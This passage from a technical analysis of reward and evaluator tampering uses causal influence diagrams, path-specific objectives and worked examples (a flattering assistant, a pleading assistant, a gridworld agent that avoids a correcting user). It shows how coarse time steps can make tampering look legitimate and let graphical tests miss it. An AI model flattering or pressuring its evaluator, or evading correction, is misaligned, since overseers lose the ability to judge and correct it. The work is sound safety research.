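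The later policy can also determine whether an incentive exists. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens on 9, 9, with one decision for each digit. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because the second then makes no difference. Carey therefore distinguishes four kinds of incentive, each of which implies the next: those that exist under every policy for the other decisions, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, and under at least one policy, optimal or not.

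The graphical test can still rule out all four kinds of incentive. Carey proves that none of them exists if the path is missing once the other decisions are treated as chance nodes. If the path is present, the diagram permits an incentive under some later policy, but that policy may be foolish. A finding of no incentive therefore extends to diagrams with many decisions better than a finding that an incentive is possible.

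A modeller can also treat the agent's whole policy as one decision. Everitt and colleagues note that this works only with a single agent and no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. They also see a problem with holding the other policies fixed, because real policies adapt. Their example is an actor-critic system, where the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward. Taken alone, it has no path from its action through the state of the world to its own utility. It still behaves as if it had an incentive to control that state, because the critic learns from the actual rewards.

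Carey describes a similar ambiguity in Q-learning, a method that learns a score for each action in each situation and then picks the action with the highest score. If the modeller treats the whole learner as an agent that maximises reward, that agent has an incentive to control the next state, but if the agent is only the part that picks the highest score, its effect on the next state is a side effect. The machine behaves the same way in both cases. A developer who defines the agent too narrowly could therefore conclude that a tampering agent has no incentive to tamper, and the graphical test would not reveal the mistake.

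Most results that cover several decisions at once address a related question, which is whether an observation is worth having. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk et al., 2022) proves the first complete graphical criterion for this and suggests instrumental control incentives as future work. It covers "soluble" diagrams, in which earlier decisions and observations contain nothing that the agent needs for a later decision but cannot see when making it. An assistant that forgets its previous drafts breaks this condition, because it cannot tell whether a high score came from a good draft or a lenient manager. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) extends the analysis to some diagrams that break the condition. These results bear on tampering because some paths through the evaluator include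 an information link to the agent's next action. If the observation is worthless, an optimal agent has no need to respond to it, so influence along that link gains the agent nothing.

### Training on the effect that avoids the evaluator

A path-specific objective is a training objective that counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a protected variable. Farquhar and colleagues define it with Pearl's path-specific effects. The designer chooses a default action ā, a policy π for the later steps and a set of arrows G′ to keep. The objective for an action a is the effect on total reward of taking a instead of ā, counting only the effect transmitted along G′.

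Protecting the evaluator means cutting every arrow into a later evaluator state from an action or from the rest of the world. Cutting only the arrows from actions would not be enough, because an action could still affect the evaluator through the path A_1 → S_2 → E_3. The arrows from each evaluator state to the next remain, so the evaluator can still change by itself.

Their Proposition 1 has two parts. Once these arrows are gone, no directed path runs from the action to any later evaluator state, so by the path criterion the agent has no instrumental control incentive over them. The proposition also gives a simple formula for the objective. Written with E for the protected state, it is

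U(π, a, E_ā) − U(π, ā),

where E_ā is the course the evaluator would have followed after the default action. The second term does not depend on a, so a designer can drop it. What remains is the ordinary total reward, calculated as if the agent took action a while the evaluator followed its default course.

The formula holds because every arrow through which the action could influence the evaluator now carries its default value. Each evaluator state therefore takes its default value, and the rest of the model depends on a as before. In the assistant example, the default is a plain draft (ā) followed by another plain draft, so default leniency is zero throughout. A flattering first draft then earns 1 + 2 = 3, and a plain one earns 2 + 2 = 4.

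An agent that is optimal for this objective behaves like an ordinary reward-maximiser in the cut diagram, so its incentives have to be read from that diagram. It still acts in the real world, where its actions can influence the evaluator. The designer has to calculate the objective in a simulation, because no experiment can measure it beyond a single step without further assumptions.

### Choosing the evaluator's default course

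The default action covers only one step, and the policy for later steps can bring tampering back in. If the assistant expects to flatter in its second draft, the evaluator's course after a plain first draft already includes the leniency from the second. Farquhar and colleagues therefore discuss how to choose the evaluator's entire default course, and suggest three ways:

| Default course | How the designer sets it | When it works |
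|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulates how the evaluator would change if a trusted policy were acting | The whole system can be simulated well |
| State baseline | Applies a rule for how the evaluator changes from its present state | Its natural drift is known |
| Fixed state | Holds the evaluator at its present value | The value can be recorded and would change little |

The policy baseline is considered the most principled of the three, and the other two are considered heuristics. Whichever the designer picks, the imputed values must not depend on the action being judged, even indirectly. If the values follow the agent's actual policy and the real dynamics, the objective becomes the ordinary one and the incentive to tamper returns.

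In the assistant's case the choice makes no difference, because leniency adds the same amount to every draft's score. It matters when the evaluator's state determines which actions score well. In the gridworld, the agent plans to deliver rocks if it holds the wrongly set multipliers fixed. With a policy baseline, it plans to deliver diamonds if the trusted policy walks to the user, who corrects the multipliers.

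In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues study this second arrangement and call it a counterfactual reward function. The agent acts in the real world, but its rewards come from the evaluator that would have existed if a safe policy had been acting. The agent may still have an incentive to learn more about that evaluator, and they warn that it might do so by objectionable means, such as interrogating the user. It may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the manager notices a mistake in one of the assistant's drafts and starts scoring accuracy more strictly. If the safe policy would not have made the mistake, the assistant keeps working to the old standard.

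A fixed state avoids this problem if the agent updates it at every step. The present standard then governs the next decision, whether it has been corrected or has slipped. An assistant trained this way would not make the manager lenient to raise its later scores, but it would make use of leniency that already existed.

### When the evaluator works through the agent's own next action

Holding the evaluator fixed when adding up future rewards removes the path A_1 → E_2 → R_2. An unrolled diagram has another path that is easy to miss:

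A_1 → E_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3.

The action changes the evaluator, the changed evaluator determines what the agent tries to achieve next, and the agent's next action changes the world. None of these arrows runs directly from an evaluator state to a reward, so a modeller who checked only for such arrows would miss this path.

Everitt and colleagues analyse this path for agents that use current-RF (reward function) optimisation. They credit the idea to Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2007 that an agent should judge simulated futures by its current reward function. At step k, the agent replaces the ordinary sum of R(S_t; E_t) over future steps with the sum of R(S_t; E_k). The agent cannot influence E_k, because E_k is fixed before it acts.

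Such an agent's objective changes whenever the evaluator does, so its plans may be time-inconsistent. In the gridworld, it might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that account for this inconsistency when planning from agents that ignore it.

For the gridworld, the difference follows from judging the three ways of playing by the starting multipliers, which give +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond:

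| What happens | Observed reward | Value by the starting multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent visits the user and delivers the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| It walks around the user and delivers the rock | 1 | 1 |
| It walks around the user, flips the diamond multiplier and delivers both | 2 | 0 |

An agent that considers time-inconsistency expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function is in place at the time. It predicts that visiting the user would lead it to deliver the diamond, which it currently counts as a loss, so it walks around the user and delivers the rock. It also avoids the multiplier tiles. Unlike an ordinary agent, it does not rewrite its evaluator for more reward, but avoiding the user to prevent correction is still tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition.

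If an agent ignores time-inconsistency, it plans as if it will control all its later actions and keep pursuing its present objective. It expects to deliver the rock whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to take a detour. It crosses the user's tile, the user corrects the multipliers, and it pursues diamonds from then on. Its planning diagram has no arrow from E_2 to A_2, so the path above is broken. The correction works because that arrow still exists in the real world.

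The general results depend on which other arrows are missing. Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative if it does not help to predict how the world will change. Otherwise an agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.
- It is state-based if it scores the state of the world and takes no account of which reward function is in force at the time. A scoring program that gave points for its own survival would break this one.

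Under all three, the only instrumental goal that an agent that considers time-inconsistency can have for its reward function is to preserve it. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. This second result requires only that the reward function be private and state-based. The agent assumes that its later selves will not observe later reward functions, so it has no use for any information those functions might contain.

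Which agent is better depends on whether designers worry more about accidents to the evaluator or about an agent that resists correction. An agent that preserves its reward function will protect it from damage, but will also resist correction when the function is bad. Developers may also get one kind of agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, naturally consider time-inconsistency. Q-learning, which learns from the best next action available, may naturally ignore it.

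Privacy is the assumption most likely to fail when the evaluator is human. If a lenient manager also hands out easier work, the evaluator state affects the task as well as the reward, and the path A_1 → E_2 → S_3 → R_3 remains for both kinds of agent. The path-specific objective blocks this path too, because it uses the evaluator's default course wherever the evaluator state enters the calculation. The designer then has to predict how the world would have responded to an evaluator state that never occurred, which is harder for a manager than for a multiplier tile.

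### Influence without an incentive

The assistant can still influence the manager after its incentive to do so is removed. If encouragement made a draft more useful in the assistant's example, a flattering first draft might have quality 3 instead of 1. Under the path-specific objective, it would then be worth 3 + 2 = 5 and a plain one 4. The assistant would flatter to improve the draft, and the manager would become one unit more lenient, exactly as if the assistant had intended it, even though the training verdict would still be that there is no incentive to tamper.

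*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raised the main objection to path-specific objectives, against an early proposal of this kind. As Farquhar and colleagues report it, an agent may systematically influence a protected state without any incentive to do so, if that state and the agent's utility carry information about each other. Their example is a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. A recommender that only looks for interesting content will radicalise that user, and their recommender simulation showed the same kind of drift.

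Farquhar and colleagues accept the objection and respond by requiring the protected state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to change it for the worse. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Their method is meant for states that are easy to harm deliberately but hard to harm through ordinary behaviour.

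Stability is hard to verify because a single harmful example proves that a state is unstable, but no comparable proof exists that a state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as an empirical matter of degree. They think it may be reasonable to assume for a reward function that can be isolated, or for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. The assumption seems reasonable for a program on a separate computer but not for a manager who reads the assistant's drafts every day, since every draft has some effect on what the manager expects.

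Carey also defines an impact incentive, which includes side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a given distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. In a diagram with one decision, this is possible whenever the decision has directed paths to both the variable and a utility node, even if the two paths share no node after the decision. The cut that removes the control incentive changes only the agent's objective, so the impact remains possible as long as the agent's real actions can affect the evaluator.

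Designers can discourage such impact with a penalty for moving the variable away from its baseline. But Carey notes that the agent then gains a control incentive over that variable, because it gets more reward by keeping the variable near the baseline. Carey recommends the penalty when designers know how the variable ought to behave and want to prevent any drift, and a path-specific objective when they object only to manipulation. The penalty is a bad fit when people expect to correct the evaluator. If the baseline does not include the correction, an agent penalized for every change in the manager's standards has a reason to obstruct whoever tries to improve them.

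## What happens to the verdict when the time step is made longer?

If a developer tests the manager's leniency less often, the diagram has fewer copies of the evaluator state. The two-draft example had two copies, E_2 after the first draft and E_3 after the second. A flattering first draft raised the total reward by 5, losing 1 because the draft was poorer and gaining 6 through the manager's leniency. If the developer tests leniency only once, after the second draft, the diagram has no E_2.

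The first score was R_2 = S_2 + 3E_2. Without E_2, the developer has to write it in terms of the remaining variables. Since S_2 = 2 − A_1 and E_2 = A_1, the score becomes R_2 = 2 − A_1 + 3A_1 = 2 + 2A_1. This equation is correct, because flattery does raise the first score by 2, but in the new diagram that effect does not pass through any copy of the evaluator state. Only the 3 units that reach the second score through E_3 still count as tampering. The apparently legitimate part of the gain has therefore risen from −1 to +2, and an assistant trained on a path-specific objective that protects only E_3 would flatter.

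### What survives when variables are removed

Statisticians call this operation marginalisation. It removes variables from a causal model while keeping the model's predictions about the remaining ones. The modeller solves the unwanted variables' equations to express each one in terms of the remaining variables and the noise, then substitutes these expressions wherever the unwanted variables appeared. Boeken and Mooij define marginalisation this way for models whose variables are whole curves in time, and prove that marginalising a model that is simple in the sense of Bongers and colleagues gives another simple model.

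For simple models, predictions about the remaining variables are guaranteed to stay the same, even under interventions. In the two-draft example, the total effect of flattery is still 5, and the model still correctly predicts what would happen if someone reset the manager's leniency just before the second score.

Lengthening the time step is a special case of subsampling, which Boeken and Mooij define as marginalising the intervals between chosen moments. Going from daily to weekly copies, for example, marginalises six of every seven copies. Different processes can lead to the same coarser model, so the coarser model does not in general determine the finer one.

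The guarantee does not cover a tampering verdict, because the verdict concerns variables that are no longer in the model. The coarser model correctly gives 3 units as the reward that passed through the manager's leniency after the second draft, but the developer wanted the total that passed through leniency at any time, which is 6. The two amounts are the same only if the diagram includes enough copies of E to represent every route through the evaluator.

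Lengthening the time step can also affect the noise terms. If the manager is in a good mood between two tests, that mood may raise both the next measured leniency and the next score. Once the intermediate copies are removed, this single disturbance enters the equations for both variables, so their noise terms are no longer independent. Boeken and Mooij draw a two-headed arrow in such cases. An ordinary influence diagram has no such arrow, so the modeller has to add a chance node for the common cause.

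A decision has no function to substitute until someone specifies a policy. A modeller who drops the assistant's decisions on Tuesday and Wednesday must therefore first assume how it would have behaved on those days. The arrows of the weekly diagram then depend on that assumption, and the diagram no longer has a node for analysing the assistant's incentives on Tuesday.

### Pressure that pays only by softening the evaluator

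The next case is invented, and its figures are original calculations. It shows how the verdict changes as the time step gets longer while the process stays the same.

Suppose that the assistant can plead with the manager for better marks. P is the pressure this puts on the manager, E is the manager's leniency and R is the assistant's running score, each measured as a departure from its usual level. A prime stands for a rate of change:

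P′ = −P

E′ = P − E

R′ = E − 0.5P − R

Pressure fades by itself. Leniency grows under pressure and fades without it. Leniency raises the score, but pressure directly lowers it, because an assistant does worse work while pleading. Pleading can therefore raise the score only by making the evaluator more lenient.

The assistant applies one unit of pressure at time 0, when leniency and the score are both zero. Solving the equations in order gives pressure P = e^−t, leniency E = t·e^−t, and score R = ½t(t − 1)·e^−t. The score is below its usual level until time 1 and above it afterwards. At a horizon of T = 2, the total effect of the unit of pressure on the score is e^−2 ≈ 0.135.

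If the manager's leniency had been fixed at zero throughout, the last equation would have been R′ = −0.5P − R, and the score at time 2 would have been −0.135. The manager's leniency therefore added 0.271 to the score, while the other effects of the pleading lowered it by 0.135.

If a modeller has copies of P, E and R only at intervals of Δ, there are n = 2/Δ steps. To find the arrows between successive copies, we write the three equations as x′ = Mx, where x lists P, E and R, and M is the matrix of coefficients. The solution over one step is x(t + Δ) = e^(MΔ)·x(t), where e^(MΔ) is the matrix exponential I + MΔ + (MΔ)²/2 + … and I is the identity matrix.

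*Time to Intervene* (Ryan and Hamaker, 2021) explains why this formula adds up paths. Over a very short time Δ/k, the variables change by the factor I + MΔ/k. Multiplying k such factors adds up every path an influence can take through k tiny steps, and as k grows the product approaches e^(MΔ). Each arrow in the coarser diagram is therefore a sum over all the paths that fit between two copies.

Here the sum is short. M equals −I + N, where N contains only the three influences between different variables: 1 from P to E, 1 from E to R and −0.5 from P to R. Squaring N leaves a single entry, the 1 for the route P → E → R, and cubing it leaves nothing, because no route has three links. So e^(MΔ) = e^−Δ·(I + ΔN + Δ²N²/2). Apart from the common factor e^−Δ, the arrows for one step are:

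| | From P | From E | From R |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the next P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To the next E | Δ | 1 | 0 |
| To the next R | Δ²/2 − Δ/2 | Δ | 1 |

The remaining task is to add up the contributions of all paths from the first P to the last R. Every path has n arrows, so the common factors multiply to e^−2. A path that meets no sampled E must cross directly from P to R in one of the n steps. These paths contribute n(Δ²/2 − Δ/2)·e^−2, which equals (Δ − 1)·e^−2 because nΔ = 2. A path through E must cross from P to E in one step and from E to R in a later one. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 such pairs of steps contributes Δ²·e^−2, for a total of (2 − Δ)·e^−2. The two totals add up to e^−2 for every step length.

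| Steps n | Step length Δ | Part that meets no sampled E | Part through E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.135 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.068 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.2 | −0.108 | 0.244 |
| Limit | → 0 | −0.135 | 0.271 |

With one time step, the whole gain looks legitimate, but with many steps, the legitimate part is a loss equal in size to the net gain, and the evaluator contributes twice the net gain. The verdict reverses even though the assistant, the manager and the final score are the same in every row.

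The graphical test gets the three versions of the tampering question wrong at different step lengths. With a single step, the diagram has arrows from the first P to the last E and from the first E to the last R, but no path from P through E to R. The test therefore wrongly rules out any incentive to control the evaluator. This error is serious because the test is best at ruling out incentives. Two steps are enough to correct it, since the diagram can then include the path P → E → R.

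The quantitative verdict and the training verdict have the right sign only when the diagram has three or more steps. A path-specific objective built on the one-step diagram would credit the assistant with 0.135 for pleading, so the assistant would plead. With two steps it would be indifferent, and with three or more it would have a reason not to plead.

The running score builds up over the whole period, so setting the manager's leniency back to zero at the final instant would not change it. An arrow from the last E to the last R would therefore be false, and adding it would not repair the one-step diagram, even though scores depend on leniency.

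### How hidden leniency gets into the direct arrow

The arrow from P to the next R combines the harm that pressure does to the work, −Δ/2, with a gain from leniency, Δ²/2. This gain arises when leniency develops and affects the score before the next sample. Over all n steps, the harm adds up to −1 and the gain to Δ, each multiplied by e^−2. The error in the legitimate part is therefore exactly Δ·e^−2, so halving the step halves the error. Even with ten steps, the estimated loss is a fifth too small.

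When Δ is 1, the two terms cancel. Boeken and Mooij count one variable as a parent of another only if the function for the second actually depends on the first, so the arrow from P to R disappears at this step length. A reader of the diagram would conclude that pleading affects the score only through the evaluator, even though it harms the work at every moment.

Observing for longer does not correct the verdict. Over a horizon T, the part of the effect that passes through no sampled E is ½T(Δ − 1)·e^−T, and its sign depends only on whether the time step Δ is longer or shorter than 1. With a time step of 2, even a year of records would make the pleading look like honest work.

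How short the time step must be to give the right sign also depends on how harmful the act is. If the coefficient 0.5 in the score equation is replaced by c, the legitimate part at horizon 2 is (Δ − 2c)·e^−2, so the sign is right only when Δ is less than 2c. With c = 0.1, ten steps are not enough, because Δ is then 0.2 and the legitimate part is exactly zero. Mildly harmful acts are the hardest to classify, since a little hidden leniency is enough to offset the harm.

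With few samples, their timing matters too. If the modeller takes a single intermediate sample at time s, the part that avoids it is (1 − s)²·e^−2. This is 0.034 for a sample at time 0.5 and falls to zero at time 1. It is never negative, so the modeller could not discover from a single sample, at any time, that pleading hurts the work.

### The same problem in epidemiology and psychology

Epidemiologists face a milder form of this problem when they ask whether an effect runs through a measured intermediate variable. De Stavola and Daniel (2016), in *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology*, call it the difference between processes and snapshots, and point to a cautionary paper by Aalen and colleagues (2016) on using causal diagrams. Their example is the effect of nutrition on the risk of type II diabetes. If the whole effect runs through body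 mass index, it runs through the entire course of the index over the years, so a study that measures the index on a few occasions will find that only part of the effect is mediated.

The pressure example can quantify this if pleading no longer harms the work, so that R′ = E − R. The whole effect, 0.271, then passes through the evaluator. The same count of paths gives 1 − 1/n as the share that meets a sampled E, which is none with one step, half with two, three quarters with four and nine tenths with ten. The coarser diagram understates the evaluator's role but never turns a gain into a loss. The sign reverses in the table because the legitimate part of the effect and the part through the evaluator have opposite signs, which is the case that worries people about tampering.

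Ryan and Hamaker found reversals in models that psychologists use to choose targets for treatment. In these models, each of a person's symptoms depends on all the symptoms at the previous measurement, and researchers commonly read each coefficient as the direct effect of one symptom on another. Ryan and Hamaker's example includes stress, anxiety, self-consciousness and physical discomfort. The coefficient from anxiety to discomfort is +0.077 when measurements are an hour apart, but strongly negative when they are half an hour apart. In the continuous process behind both, anxiety lowers the rate of change of discomfort, with a coefficient of −7.3.

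The coefficient of stress on discomfort is misleading in another way. It is 0.05 at one hour, although stress has no moment-to-moment effect on discomfort, because the influence travels through the other variables between measurements. A tampering path can turn into a direct arrow in the same way. Squaring the matrix of half-hour coefficients gives the one-hour coefficients, each of which combines every route of two half-hour links between a pair of variables into a single number. Ryan and Hamaker therefore argue that such a coefficient is a total effect over its interval, whatever the interval is.

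Two interventions together separate direct from indirect effects in continuous time. A "pulse" changes the cause at one moment, and a "press" holds the intermediate variables fixed for the whole interval. In the pressure example, a pulse of pleading combined with a press that holds the manager's leniency at zero gives −0.135, the limit in the table. Holding leniency at zero only at the sampled moments is a weaker intervention, because leniency can rise again between them. The limit is not necessarily the right answer for a tampering verdict.

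Ryan and Hamaker's coefficients change sign partly because the effect itself does: anxiety lowers discomfort soon afterwards and raises it slightly later. Both signs are correct for the total effects over their own intervals, but it is a mistake to call either effect direct. In the table for the pleading assistant, by contrast, the horizon stays at 2, so the total effect stays the same and only its division between the evaluator and everything else changes. A developer who checks whether the coarse and fine models predict the same final score will find that they match exactly, and may wrongly conclude that their verdicts agree too.

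Ryan and Hamaker also analysed real data from one person who rated self-doubt, fatigue, irritation and restlessness 1,476 times over 239 days. The gaps between ratings ranged from 13.5 minutes to 42.1 hours, with a median of about two hours. A model that ignored the gaps gave several relationships the opposite sign from the continuous-time model, including the effect of fatigue on self-doubt. The true relationships are unknown, so this does not prove which model was right, but it does show that the choice of model can change signs in ordinary data as well as in equations designed to demonstrate the problem. Interpreting the estimates as effects of interventions, as Ryan and Hamaker do, also assumes that the model has the correct form, that no common cause is missing and that intervening on one variable leaves the other relationships intact.

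### Averages instead of snapshots

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by recording the average leniency over each week, so that no moment goes unrecorded. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, examine when summaries of this kind support correct causal statements. They study two variables, with X influencing Y but not the reverse:

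X_{t+1} = αX_t + noise

Y_{t+1} = βX_t + γY_t + noise

Summarizing the process as a single arrow from X to Y, with a coefficient estimated from simultaneous values of X and Y, can misstate the effect of a lasting intervention on X. In the long run, the estimated coefficient is αβ/(1 − αγ), but if someone holds X at a constant level, Y settles at β/(1 − γ) times that level. With the invented values α = γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the estimate is 0.67 and the real effect is 2. They differ because the intervention sets X at every moment, while the estimate uses its value at only one.

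Janzing and colleagues show that weighted averages can remove the mismatch if the weights for X are chosen to suit those for Y. If Y is measured at a single moment, the matching summary of X is a weighted sum of its past values, with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step back. The two variables generally need different weights, and the right ones depend on the dynamics, so there is no particular reason to expect ordinary weekly averages of both to be correct.

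Their result concerns total effects in a system with no feedback or intermediate variable, so it does not extend to the part of an effect that runs through an evaluator. Unlike snapshots, weekly averages of flattery and leniency also bring back the loop that unrolling removed.

### When a longer step is safe

The modeller can remove some copies of the evaluator state without changing the verdict if every path from the action to a reward that passes through the evaluator contains at least one retained evaluator node. This assumes that the finer diagram is acyclic, that the modeller keeps the action and the rewards and removes other variables by exact marginalisation, and that the policy for any other decisions is fixed.

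The graphical verdict is the same in the finer and coarser diagrams. Marginalisation replaces a path through removed nodes with an arrow and keeps the retained nodes on it in the same order. Any path through the evaluator in the finer diagram contains a retained evaluator node, so the coarser diagram also has a path through the evaluator. Conversely, each arrow in the coarser diagram stands for at least one path in the finer one, so if the coarser diagram has a path through the evaluator, the finer one does too.

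For the quantitative verdict, imagine three runs of the finer model with identical noise:

- In the default run, the agent takes the default action.
- In the fully protected run, the agent takes the new action while every evaluator node stays at its value from the default run.
- In the partly protected run, the agent takes the new action while only the retained evaluator nodes stay at their default values, and the others respond freely.

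In the finer diagram, the reward due to paths outside the evaluator is the reward from the fully protected run. In the coarser diagram, it is the reward from the partly protected run, because marginalisation preserves the results of interventions on the variables it keeps. We need to show that these two rewards are equal.

Suppose the reward differs between the fully protected run and the partly protected run. A variable that responds freely in both runs has the same function and noise in both, so it can differ only if one of its parents differs. We can therefore trace the difference back from the reward through its ancestors. The action and the retained evaluator nodes have the same values in both runs, so the trace can end only at an evaluator node, D, that the coarser diagram lacks. D has its default value in the fully protected run, so it must have some other value in the partly protected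 run.

Next, we compare the partly protected run with the default run and trace the differences backward from D. The retained evaluator nodes again have equal values, so this trail avoids them and can end only at the action. Joining the two trails gives a path with no retained evaluator node from the action through D to the reward. The condition rules out such a path, so the two rewards must be equal.

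The proof also gives a practical test of the condition. The modeller deletes the retained evaluator nodes from the finer diagram, then marks every node that the action can still reach and, separately, every node that can still reach a reward. The condition fails if an evaluator node that the modeller plans to drop has both marks. The verdict may still be the same, because the functions along that node's path may not transmit the action's effect, but the diagram alone cannot rule out a change.

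In the two-draft example, E_2 has both marks when the developer keeps only E_3, because flattery affects the first score through E_2. The developer can safely keep E_2 and drop E_3 to judge the first draft. If the second draft is plain, the second score becomes 2 + 3E_2, and the verdict is again −1 outside the evaluator and 6 through it. But the second draft affects its own score through E_3, so a diagram for judging both drafts needs both E_2 and E_3.

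Evaluators that change only at known moments usually meet the condition. If a developer retrains a reward model every Sunday and nothing can alter it during the week, one copy after each retraining is enough, because any influence on the later copies must pass through that one. The condition can also hold for an evaluator that changes all the time but matters only at known moments. For example, an examiner's mood may vary from hour to hour, but if the examiner marks every script at five o'clock and has no other influence on the candidates, one copy at five o'clock is enough.

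The manager in the pressure example meets neither description. Leniency continuously responds to pleading and affects the score, so an influence can pass from P through E to R between any two samples. No regular sampling of that process satisfies the condition exactly, though a shorter step leaves less time for this to happen.

The condition applies only to evaluator nodes, which suggests using a shorter step for the evaluator than for everything else. Boeken and Mooij's definition extends to variables sampled at different times. In the pressure example, a modeller can keep E at all ten steps of the ten-step diagram and keep P and R only at the beginning and the end. The part outside the evaluator is still −0.108. Using the same number of snapshots for the assistant's drafts instead, and testing leniency only at the beginning and the end, would give +0.135.

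Applying the test requires knowing the finer diagram, or at least which influences could have occurred between two records. Weekly records don't show this, so a developer who has only those records must argue from how the evaluator works, specifically when its standards can change and what they can affect before the next record.

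## What happens to the verdict when the time step is made shorter?

The pleading example seems to support the remark by Everitt and colleagues that "sufficiently fine-grained time steps should make little difference". As the step got shorter, the part of the gain that ran through the manager's leniency approached 0.271. But they were defending step-by-step models in general and didn't mention tampering verdicts. In their conclusions, they list their reliance on discrete time among the restrictions that later work could lift.

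### Evaluators with set update times

The remark holds exactly for an evaluator that changes only at set moments, such as a reward model that a developer retrains every night. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write video scripts. A second model, which does not learn, scores each script against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. In one version of the method, all scripts of a given type share a rubric of six criteria. A third model revises this rubric five times at even intervals, and each accepted revision takes effect at the next training step. For 2D animation, training lasted 132 steps and the first revision came at step 22.

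Suppose one diagram has a copy of the rubric for each of the six periods between revisions, and another has a copy for each of the 132 steps. The extra copies only repeat the rubric already in force. A script can influence the evaluator only through a revision, so its influence always passes through the first copy of a new rubric, which both diagrams contain. This meets the condition for a safe change of step, so the two diagrams give the same verdict on any script.

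The finer diagram does add some detail about timing. Each revision draws on scripts from the latest three training steps, so a script from step 5 has no direct arrow to the rubric of step 23. It can affect that rubric only by changing what the model learns to write in the meantime.

The rubric can change within a single training step. In another version of RARE, each request has its own rubric and the model writes eight scripts for it. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, the third model may replace that criterion, and the judge marks the same eight scripts by the new one before the writing model learns from the scores. The scripts can therefore change the criteria used to score them. A diagram with one copy of E at the start of each training step omits this effect. It needs another copy between the writing and the final scoring, but dividing the step further would add nothing.

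### Single acts shrink with the step

A human manager's leniency doesn't change on a fixed schedule, so a modeller can keep shortening the time step. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a fixed policy's value in the stepped model converges to its value in continuous time as the step shrinks. Shortening the step therefore does no harm when estimating how much reward a fixed policy earns.

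Shortening the time step requires the modeller to rescale the rewards and the discounting, which counts later rewards for less. Suppose a compliment reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 today and increases it by 1 in a week, and the agent discounts by 1 per cent per step. With daily steps, the later reward is worth 0.99^7 = 0.93, so the agent gains from giving the compliment. With hourly steps and the same 1 per cent, it is worth only 0.99^168 = 0.18, so the agent loses by giving it. The incentive to tamper disappears only because the modeller left the discount unchanged, which makes the agent more short-sighted as the step shrinks. Tallec and colleagues avoid this by raising the discount factor to the power of the step length.

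Even with the right scaling, a single act loses its influence as the time step shrinks. In the pleading example, the assistant applied all its pressure in one burst at time 0. Suppose instead that it decides at each step whether to push, and that a push adds pressure at rate 1 throughout the step. Pressure still fades at rate 1, so during a push P′ = 1 − P. If pressure starts at zero, one push leaves 1 − e^−Δ units at the end of the step.

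The other equations stay as they were. A push during a short interval then adds ½τ²e^−τ times the length of that interval to the final score by way of leniency, where τ is the time remaining. Adding this up over each step, with a horizon of 2, gives these original calculations:

| Step Δ | Pressure left by one push | Largest effect of one push through leniency | Effect of pushing at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
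| 1 | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.323 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.027 | 0.323 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.323 |

A developer who ignores any effect below 0.05 would flag both pushes at the longest step, since the second adds 0.080. At a step of 0.1, the developer would clear all twenty pushes, although their combined effect is exactly the same. Carey's impact incentive has this weakness if a modeller applies it to one decision at a time, because it counts only changes larger than a given distance.

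The graphical verdict stays the same because it doesn't depend on the size of an effect. The direction of the quantitative verdict doesn't change either. For a very short first push, the gain through leniency is about 0.271Δ and the net gain is about 0.135Δ, so the evaluator still contributes about twice the net gain. Only a fixed threshold per act fails, because both gains shrink in proportion to Δ.

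Reinforcement learning researchers met another form of this problem decades ago. Q-learning scores each action by the total reward from taking it for one step and then continuing as usual. Over a step of length δt, the choice of action changes both the immediate reward and the next state by amounts proportional to δt, so the scores of all actions in a given state approach one another as the step shrinks. Tallec and colleagues prove that in the limit the scores contain no information about which action is better. In their experiments, standard deep Q-learning methods broke down at small time steps.

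Leemon Baird described this collapse in 1994 and proposed advantage updating, a method that learns the difference between an action's score and the value of the state, divided by the length of the step. Tallec and colleagues prove that, as the step shrinks, this ratio approaches a limit that still distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

The collapse also affects the training verdict. Suppose a developer trains the assistant on a path-specific objective that gives flattery a slightly lower value than a plain draft. When the time step is short, the difference may be smaller than the error in the assistant's estimates, and the assistant may then choose between the two more or less at random. The developer would learn little from its behaviour about whether the objective had removed the incentive.

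*Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) compares whole distributions of reward as well as averages. When the environment is random, the distance between the distributions for two actions can shrink in proportion to only the square root of the time step. Cutting the step by a factor of 100 then divides the difference in averages by 100 but the distance between distributions by only 10. An auditor who compared the distributions of scores after flattering and plain drafts could therefore use a shorter step before the effect became too small to see, but with a fixed threshold the auditor would still clear everything once the step was short enough.

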